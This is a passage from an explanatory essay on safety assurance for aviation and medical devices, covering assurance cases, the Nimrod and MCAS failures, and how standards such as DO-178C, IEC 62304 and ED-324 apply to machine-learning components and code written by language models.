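Manufacturers found the change difficult. Richard Chapman, an FDA branch chief, judged the first cases inadequate (Pharma Intelligence, *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, 2010). He also said that preparing the cases was delaying submissions (The Gray Sheet, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*).

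The FDA ran a pilot programme covering 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but that more pumps gained clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions. The FDA's review time did not change significantly. The agency does not report whether pumps with safety cases injured fewer patients or had fewer recalls.

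Even a fall in injuries would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because the FDA also took other steps that could each have made pumps safer. It inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers, asked for more testing in realistic conditions and offered to review software before submission.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The previous year, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the Nimrod's safety case, which was supposed to identify dangers such as this fire.

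Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to be an independent adviser, but it supported the work without examining it properly.

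In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that the format encourages this mistake. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

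Leveson also pointed out how little evidence there was that safety cases work, and the FDA's pilot did not provide the missing evidence. Graydon and Holloway make the same criticism of software standards, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer the standards. But a regulator who replaced DO-178C with safety cases would be giving up a method with a good, if ambiguous, record for one whose effect on accidents is unknown.

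The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but it can't show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave wanted to retain safety cases, but recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having people who know the aircraft write them.

### Making people look for objections

The simplest reply to Leveson is to have someone other than the author challenge the safety case's argument. Holloway and Wasson describe a step-by-step method in which a reviewer checks whether each supporting statement is believable and relevant, whether the reasoning connects it to the conclusion, and whether the result gives enough confidence for the decision. Holloway and Wasson don't claim that anyone has applied this exact method to a real project. The method also needs a reviewer who reads the documents and can delay approval, and QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that hiring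 an independent adviser doesn't guarantee this.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby went further with Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. Authors have to search for defeaters and answer them within the safety case. They also have to state what each piece of evidence establishes. *Understanding* (2026), a paper that compares the method with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge, describes this as interpreting evidence instead of merely listing it. It presents defeaters as a way to resist "forced coherence", but also identifies gaps in the method, such as how to show that people have really grasped the argument.

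One way to weigh evidence under Assurance 2.0 is to ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)]

The pump manufacturer claims that nothing can both make the motor run too fast and disable the limiter. The limiter would have passed its 300,000 tests whether or not it shared a sensor with the control program, because the test equipment always supplied a correct signal. The probability of passing is therefore the same whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the tests are no evidence for the claim. This comparison addresses confirmation bias directly because it makes the author consider what the evidence would look like if the claim were wrong, although the author still has to think of the ways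 it could be wrong.

Lists of common mistakes can help with that. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects examples from arguments about small drones, such as the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. A hundred successful flights can rule out only failure rates above about 3% per flight, by the formula for failure-free testing. Researchers have also used AI language models to suggest defeaters, which could let reviewers do a first round of criticism with little effort.

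Engineers need to record objections to a safety case, called defeaters, so that they can revisit them when the design changes. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently. It derives 16 criteria for a good record and turns them into a standard card, which covers who raised the objection, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. A card for the pump would name the version of the limiter, explain why the team accepted or dismissed the objection, and state what change should make them reconsider it.

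Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems and have not yet studied whether other engineers find them useful. The cards could also become mere paperwork, because a team that wanted a quick approval could fill in dozens with weak objections and answer each one convincingly.

### Can confidence be a number?

A reviewer may still have doubts about several parts of a safety case. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate an overall level of confidence from these doubts. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals and showed that they can give implausible results. The researchers who made the proposals had usually supported each one with a single example where the answer looked reasonable, rather than with experiments or historical data.

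A simplified calculation shows how a number can mislead. Suppose a pump has 20 hazards, and the reviewer is 99% confident that the manufacturer has controlled 19 of them but has no confidence at all about the twentieth. A method that averages these figures gives:

(19 × 0.99 + 0) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.94

The overall confidence is high, at 94%, even though the pump has a hazard that nobody has shown to be under control. Multiplying the confidence figures for each hazard would give zero here, but it would also give only 37% for a pump with 100 hazards and 99% confidence about each. That is too pessimistic if the same few doubts apply to all 100 hazards.

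Rushby is more optimistic about probabilistic methods, though he accepts that there is no generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. Work on these methods continues, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts numerical methods with qualitative defeaters, which either refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Defeaters work better for the pump. It needs a new sensor because the existing one is shared, and a slightly lower confidence score might have let the manufacturer avoid adding one.

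### Would a safety case have exposed the MCAS assumption?

Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor is a hard test for safety cases, because the design met the formal rules if the assumptions about pilots were right. Written out, the argument would have looked roughly like this:

| Step | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | One sensor is acceptable | The next two statements |
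| Severity | A false activation is no worse than "major" | Pilots stop the movement within seconds and restore the trim every time |
| Reliability | One sensor is reliable enough for a "major" failure | Service records of the sensors |
| Evidence about pilots | They coped in the simulator | A session in which the stabiliser moved 0.6 degrees |

The best reason to think a safety case would have helped is that it would have shown that the main claim depended on how pilots behave. Boeing kept its assumptions apart from its requirements, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard ratings. A specialist who saw the whole argument could have asked whether pilots would react as quickly with several alarms sounding, or why a simulation at 0.6 degrees supported a system that could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) describes this simulation and notes that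 a single device can usually meet the target for a "major" failure.

Some people outside Boeing saw the problem with far less information. In March 2019, Clive Leyman and another member of a system safety mailing list learned that MCAS activation could be hazardous. According to a message in the list's thread *Correctness by Construction*, they concluded that one sensor was "manifestly a single point of failure" and suspected a bungled safety analysis. The message gives an average life of about 90,000 operating hours for these sensors on the Boeing 747, or a failure rate of:

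1 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is close to the limit for a "major" failure condition but about 100 times too high for a "hazardous" one, so the design was acceptable only if the severity rating was right. However, Leyman and his colleague already knew that the activations were dangerous, which Boeing had misjudged.

A record of defeaters might have helped too. Three months before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, one of its engineers asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. If Boeing had recorded that question as a defeater for the earlier version and listed design changes as a reason to reopen it, someone would have had to answer it again for the much more dangerous later version.

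On the other hand, Boeing's engineers would have written the safety case, and they believed the assumption. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) explains that Boeing had relied on pilots to stop a runaway stabiliser for 60 years, starting with the 707. But on the MAX, pulling back on the control column no longer stopped the stabiliser when MCAS was moving it. An author who wanted to confirm the design could have cited those 60 years in support of the assumption and left out the change, much as the Nimrod's long service reassured the people who wrote its safety case.

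A safety case could also have gone out of date, as Boeing's formal safety assessment did when the company extended MCAS to low speeds. Rose (2024) quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that MCAS "invalidated aircraft-level assumptions" about how crews respond to false angle-of-attack readings. To notice this, someone would have had to re-examine the argument for the whole aircraft, including parts Boeing had not changed.

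If Boeing had been required to submit the full argument and revise it after the redesign, the FAA's specialists would probably have found the weak step. A safety case that stayed in Boeing's files would have helped much less, because the company's engineers could have recorded their June 2016 decision against a redesign as the answer to the objection.

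## Applying the standards to machine learning

Boeing's engineers chose the rule by which MCAS moved the stabiliser and wrote it down, so a reviewer could have challenged it. Machine learning produces software without such rules. A training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the software's answers match a large set of examples. The resulting model may work very well, but nobody chose the individual weights or can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

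### A sign reader under DO-178C

Suppose an airliner has a camera that photographs taxiway signs and a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic) that sorts the photographs into types such as "no entry" or "no sign". The developers fixed the weights after training, so the network no longer learns. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a similar system, puts that system at Level D if it only gives pilots information and at Level C in a more autonomous version. If its output contributes directly to automatic control of the aircraft, it belongs at Level B or A.

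The program that runs the network is ordinary code. Most of it repeats a calculation like this one, which first adds up the inputs multiplied by their weights and then replaces a negative total with zero:

`total := total + weight[i] * input[i];`

`if total < 0 then total := 0;`

DO-178C suits this code well because a low-level requirement can describe the arithmetic exactly, and reviewers can compare the code with it. The compiler fits the standard less well. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, explain that TVM, a compiler for neural networks, transforms the calculation so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each step for inspection, and used it to run a small network in a simulator.

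Configuration control also works, as long as the team extends it to the weights, the training photographs, their labels and the training program. The trouble starts with the weights themselves:

| What DO-178C requires | The sign reader |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Possible, such as "detect a no-entry sign from 85 metres", though nobody can fully define what a sign looks like |
| Low-level requirements | Possible for the arithmetic, but not for the weights |
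| Traceability | The code traces to requirements. A weight traces only to a training run |
| Tests based on requirements | Possible, but they cover a tiny sample of all photographs |
| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve, and nearly meaningless |
| Configuration control | Works, if it includes the training data |

No low-level requirement explains why a model's weight is 0.0371 rather than 0.0372. Treating the weights as a parameter data file doesn't help, because someone would have to verify that each value is correct, and a single weight has no correct value. The difficulty begins at Level C, where DO-178C first calls for low-level requirements.

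Structural coverage fails in a different way. One photograph makes the program run the two lines above millions of times, with some totals negative and others positive. That covers every statement and both outcomes of the decision. Since the decision has only one condition, it also achieves MC/DC. If the team replaced all the weights with random numbers, the program could no longer read signs, but the same photograph would probably still give full coverage.

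A network can also learn behaviour that its requirements don't include. If most of the "no entry" signs in the training set stood on wet grass, the network might partly rely on the grass to recognise the sign. Under DO-178C, developers would have to submit this behaviour for safety assessment because it goes beyond the requirements, but they could do so only if they knew about it.

### The same network in an infusion pump

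Suppose the manufacturer of the morphine pump adds a camera that reads the syringe label, so that the pump can calculate its flow rate. The manufacturer downloads a network that another company trained on everyday photographs, then trains it further on drug labels. If the network reads 10 milligrams per millilitre as 1, the pump could deliver ten times the intended dose. Unless a safeguard outside the software protects against this error, the label reader is in Class C.

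IEC 62304's assumption that software will fail is realistic for machine learning, since every practical image classifier makes some mistakes. The rest of the standard is harder to apply because its terms are meant for software written by people.

The downloaded network is SOUP (software of unknown provenance), because it was not developed for a medical device. Checking the supplier's list of known faults will reveal very little, because no such list would include an error as specific as misreading 10 as 1 on a creased label. Once the manufacturer has trained the network further, the weights are no longer the supplier's. The sensible reading is that the original network remains SOUP, while the retrained one is the manufacturer's own software and needs the full Class C work.

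That work includes a detailed design for each software unit, and the manufacturer decides what a unit is. If each layer is a unit, the design can describe the layer's arithmetic with no reference to drug labels. If the whole network is one unit, the manufacturer can verify it against a criterion such as "reads 99.9% of test labels correctly". This is more useful, but the standard doesn't specify the percentage or the test labels, so a manufacturer could comply with a low percentage and easy photographs.

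Retraining a network changes the software, even if the code stays the same. IEC 62304 tells manufacturers to repeat the development activities that a change affects. For ordinary code, an engineer can often show that a change to the display does not affect the motor control. Retraining may alter every weight, so the manufacturer should repeat every test of the network.

A new version of a network can have a lower overall error rate and still make errors that the old one didn't. Suppose the old network misread 40 of 10,000 test labels and the new one misreads 25, but the old one read 10 of those 25 correctly. One of these ten new errors might concern morphine. The manufacturer has to compare the two versions label by label to find them.

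### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, adapted this into a W by adding a second V. For the sign reader, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the network has to handle, such as airports, weather, light and taxiing speed.
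2. The team collects and labels photographs that represent those conditions, and keeps some of them out of training.
3. It trains the network and tests it on the photographs it kept back.
4. It writes an exact description of the trained network.
5. Programmers implement that description on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C.
6. The team verifies the network again on that computer, and someone independently checks the data and the training.

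The first three steps replace the missing low-level requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes this as a change from complete requirements to a complete description of operating conditions, and from tracing code to tracing data and models.

This is a reasonable substitute, but it has the same weakness as the process it replaces. If nobody thinks of snow when defining the operating conditions, the training and test sets may both lack snow-covered signs. The network will then pass every check, just as the anti-ice valve did when there was no requirement about leaks.

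Labels can also be wrong. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a network that finds runways during an approach. The network's developers had outside companies mark the edges of runways in photographs, gave them precise instructions, and checked a random sample from each batch. These steps limit the number of bad labels but don't find them all.

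### Where the aviation rules stand

The W-shaped process is the basis of ED-324, a standard that EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together and that SAE will publish as ARP6983. Their committee began by explaining, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, why developers "cannot reliably" use the existing standards for AI. In August 2025, the two organizations opened a draft for comment (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The expected publication date has since slipped by six months.

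| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft in October, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more kinds of AI | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
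| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March, EASA's responses still awaited in September |
| Second EASA rule proposal | Applies those requirements to each part of aviation | Still to come in September |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for assuring the safety of AI | Published 2024 |

EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, gives the current date for ED-324 and lists supporting documents due in mid-2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

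None of this is binding yet. EASA describes Issue 2 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although it can apply them to individual projects. Its 2025 rule proposal would go further, and EASA says it also responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports the proposal's status in September.

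EASA has kept the proposal narrow. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system could be, and would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers would instead retrain the model on the ground and treat the new version as a controlled change. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

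Fixing the weights keeps the model on the aircraft the same as the one that was tested. But the sign reader then can't adapt when an airport installs a new kind of sign, so someone has to notice the new signs and start an update.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

DO-178C avoids failure probabilities for software, but developers of a neural network routinely measure how often it is wrong. They also need to know what error rate is acceptable. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety target, and works through an example.

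EUROCAE's committee page refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI. This is misleading for a network with fixed weights, which, as Pai points out, gives the same answer every time it receives the same photograph. Its mistakes are systematic faults. They have a probability only because the photographs vary:

P(failure) = the sum of P(input) over all inputs that the network gets wrong

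In Pai's example, a camera system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so losing the warning is a "minor" failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns part of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the network misses. An average flight involves two such signs, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine 12 images. The system gives a warning if it finds the sign in enough of them.

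Suppose "enough" means six. If the network's misses were independent, it could miss the sign in 12% of individual images, and fewer than two signs in 10,000 would still go without a warning. A fairly poor network would therefore meet the target.

But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Glare that hides the sign in the first will probably hide it in the twelfth. In the worst case, the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, and the system misses 12% of signs, which is 600 times the target. The true figure lies between these extremes, so developers need to test whole encounters with signs as well as single images.

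Under the formula for failure-free testing, about 15,000 varied encounters without a miss would support a target of one miss in 5,000 with 95% confidence. A company could collect that many encounters, but not the billions that a target of 10⁻⁹ would require. Measured performance can therefore support using a trained network in a minor role, but not in one on which the whole aircraft depends.

### Networks assured to Level C

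Several research teams have tried to take a network through the whole process. The developers of a runway sign reader first showed that a version met the objectives for Level D. To reach Level C, *Runway Sign Classifier* combined extra checks on the training with architectural mitigation, in which the rest of the system limits the harm from a wrong answer.

The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* is also at Level C, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Its developers trained it on every runway it would have to detect in operation. Engineers normally try to avoid overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The developers called overfitting healthy in this case because the network would never have to find an unfamiliar runway. This makes the problem much smaller,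 but the light or weather may still differ from the training examples, and an airline that adds a destination will have to wait for a new version.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and finds that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected uses. It argues that higher levels need dedicated methods. The developers in these demonstrations judged their own compliance, and an authority examining the same evidence for a real aircraft might be stricter.

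### Does the aircraft run the network that passed the tests?

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one. The conversion can change the network's outputs. To save memory, the aircraft's computer may store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127. The order of additions can also change the outputs, because the computer rounds after each one.

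Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, offer a way to avoid repeating all the tests. For the largest error on a set of test inputs, their argument rests on a simple inequality:

error of the deployed network ≤ error of the trained network + largest difference between the two

If a network must estimate the distance to a sign to within 2 metres, and its worst error after training is 1.6 metres, the deployed copy's estimates can differ from the trained network's by up to 0.4 metres and still meet the requirement. Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, derive similar margins for other common measures. In their industrial examples, the converted networks could keep the required properties even when they used less precise numbers or ran on an embedded computer.

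Comparing the two networks closes a gap with little effort, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The guarantee covers only the inputs on which the developers compared them, and a network that matches the trained one also repeats its mistakes.

### Monitors and safety nets

Conventional software can check a network's answers when nobody can show that the network is always right. A monitor for the sign reader could compare each answer with the aircraft's position on an airport map, and warn the crew if the network reports no sign where the map shows one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) makes this kind of run-time error detection one of its two main elements, along with inherently safe design. Engineers can develop the monitor under DO-178C. But the monitor protects the aircraft only if it can recognise a wrong answer without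 making the same mistake, and the map may be out of date.

Engineers can provide stronger protection when they already have a complete list of right answers. The collision avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice using tables that cover each combination of distance, direction and other measurements. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the tables in much less space, with some errors.

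Christensen and colleagues used simplified public versions of these tables and ran their networks on every entry. The best designs agreed with at least 97% of the entries. The developers put the exceptions into a small separate table, called a safety net. In flight, the program would check the safety net first and use the network only if it found no match. The combined system gives the right answer for every entry. It takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original in the horizontal version and more than ten times less in the vertical one.

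This is the most convincing result for machine learning in a critical function, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the network. It has two limits. First, the check covers only the points in the table, and a real aircraft will usually be between them. An earlier study used mathematical proof to cover the spaces between points too, but only for fixed aircraft speeds. Second, the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

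The method doesn't work for the sign reader because no table lists the right answer for every possible photograph of a taxiway. Such a table could replace the network if it existed.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Medicine has adopted machine learning faster than aviation has. Regulators approved the first device that used machine learning to make screening decisions by itself in 2018, according to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, and the FDA has since authorised hundreds of AI-enabled devices. These devices face fewer obstacles under IEC 62304 than they would under DO-178C, because IEC 62304 demands less of the code.

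In its own draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers explain where their training and test data came from, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how the device performs for different patient groups. For the label reader, this would mean showing that the test photographs came from the kinds of hospital that will use the pump, with their lighting and brands of syringe. The draft also discussed monitoring after release.

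The FDA's approach to retraining is more unusual. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Zietsman adds that the plan specifies the performance limits that trigger a new submission.

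The pump manufacturer's plan might allow it to retrain the label reader on photographs from new hospitals if the new version makes no more errors overall and no new error on any high-risk drug. Training the label reader to read handwritten labels would fall outside the plan. Such a plan gives manufacturers a reason to fix known weaknesses quickly, which a slow approval process can discourage. The danger is that the manufacturer chooses the tests before anyone knows how the retrained network will fail.

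Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method the University of York published in 2021, covers the argument that the standards leave out. It divides a safety case for a trained model into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and add it to a written argument. They also set aside verification data that the people training the model don't see.

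AMLAS would require the label reader's manufacturer to justify the 99.9% figure by linking it to the risk of an overdose, whereas IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer simply choose it. But AMLAS starts from system safety requirements that someone else has supplied, so, like DO-178C, it depends on other engineers to find the hazards.

The second edition of IEC 62304 may not change much for trained models. The draft reportedly covers AI in an informative annex, which would offer advice but add no requirements. Manufacturers would still have to decide for themselves what counts as a unit.

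### Code written by language models

Using a language model to write ordinary code raises a different problem, which is how much the team may rely on that tool. DO-178C applies to the code itself without changes, because reviewers can read its statements and trace them to requirements.

DO-178C gives no credit for an unqualified tool, so the team has to verify the code it generates as fully as if a person had written it. EASA (2026) takes the same view of AI tools in general. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the amount of evidence should match the risk.

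Qualifying a language model as a code generator for Level A software would mean meeting TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level. The applicant would need detailed requirements for the model and evidence that it meets them, which is hard to produce because no one can fully explain how the model's weights determine its output. The only practical route is to fully verify the code the model writes, so AI-written code saves less money in aviation than elsewhere.

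The checks also have to be independent in practice. If one language model writes both the valve code and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the requirement. Using a second model helps less than expected, since different models made the same geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A model that reviews code needs qualification only if it replaces the human reviewer.

IEC 62304 has no tool qualification, so the safety class determines how closely AI-written code must be checked. Class C requires the manufacturer to verify each unit, but Class A doesn't require anyone to read the code. The manufacturer can't avoid verification by calling the code software of unknown provenance (SOUP), because it was generated specifically for the device.

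### Extend the standards or replace them?

The argument for extending the standards is that most of their requirements still apply. The sign reader needs a system safety assessment, controlled versions and correct arithmetic, just as the anti-ice valve does. ED-324 adds what is missing and relies on DO-178C for the implementation. Extending the standards also preserves habits that may matter for reasons nobody fully understands, which was Rushby's argument for changing DO-178B carefully. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet "the same standards as any other system in civil aviation". It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow their decisions.

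Those who want to replace DO-178C for machine learning argue that its central idea no longer applies. Under DO-178C, confidence in software comes from a chain of small steps, each of which a person can check against the one above, and training replaces the most important of those steps with a statistical fit. In their view, adding objectives about data doesn't restore the chain. The overarching properties avoid the problem by requiring an argument instead of a fixed set of steps, and Paul and colleagues are already working towards Level A for a trained runway alignment system.

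*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes judging a model by a limit on its failure rate instead of by how it was developed. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then test the model with many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without looking inside it. On small networks, where the exact values could be calculated, the tool's estimates were within 1% of them and took minutes instead of hours.

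That would make approval much clearer, but the method isn't precise enough for aircraft. If "within 1%" means one percentage point, the margin of error is 50 times Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a minor failure. The method also assumes that the model's scores follow a particular statistical pattern, which they don't always do. Making small changes to a photograph of a clean sign also won't show how the model performs when snow covers the sign.

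For minor and major failures, extension looks like the better choice. The targets are modest enough to test, and the Level C demonstrations suggest that the process is workable. Valot and colleagues note that ED-324 and EASA's guidance are limited to those two categories. For catastrophic failures, neither side has a method that works on a network like the sign reader. To use such a network where its failure could be catastrophic, a manufacturer would need to design the aircraft so that conventional software, or a pilot with enough time to react, can prevent the accident when the network is wrong.
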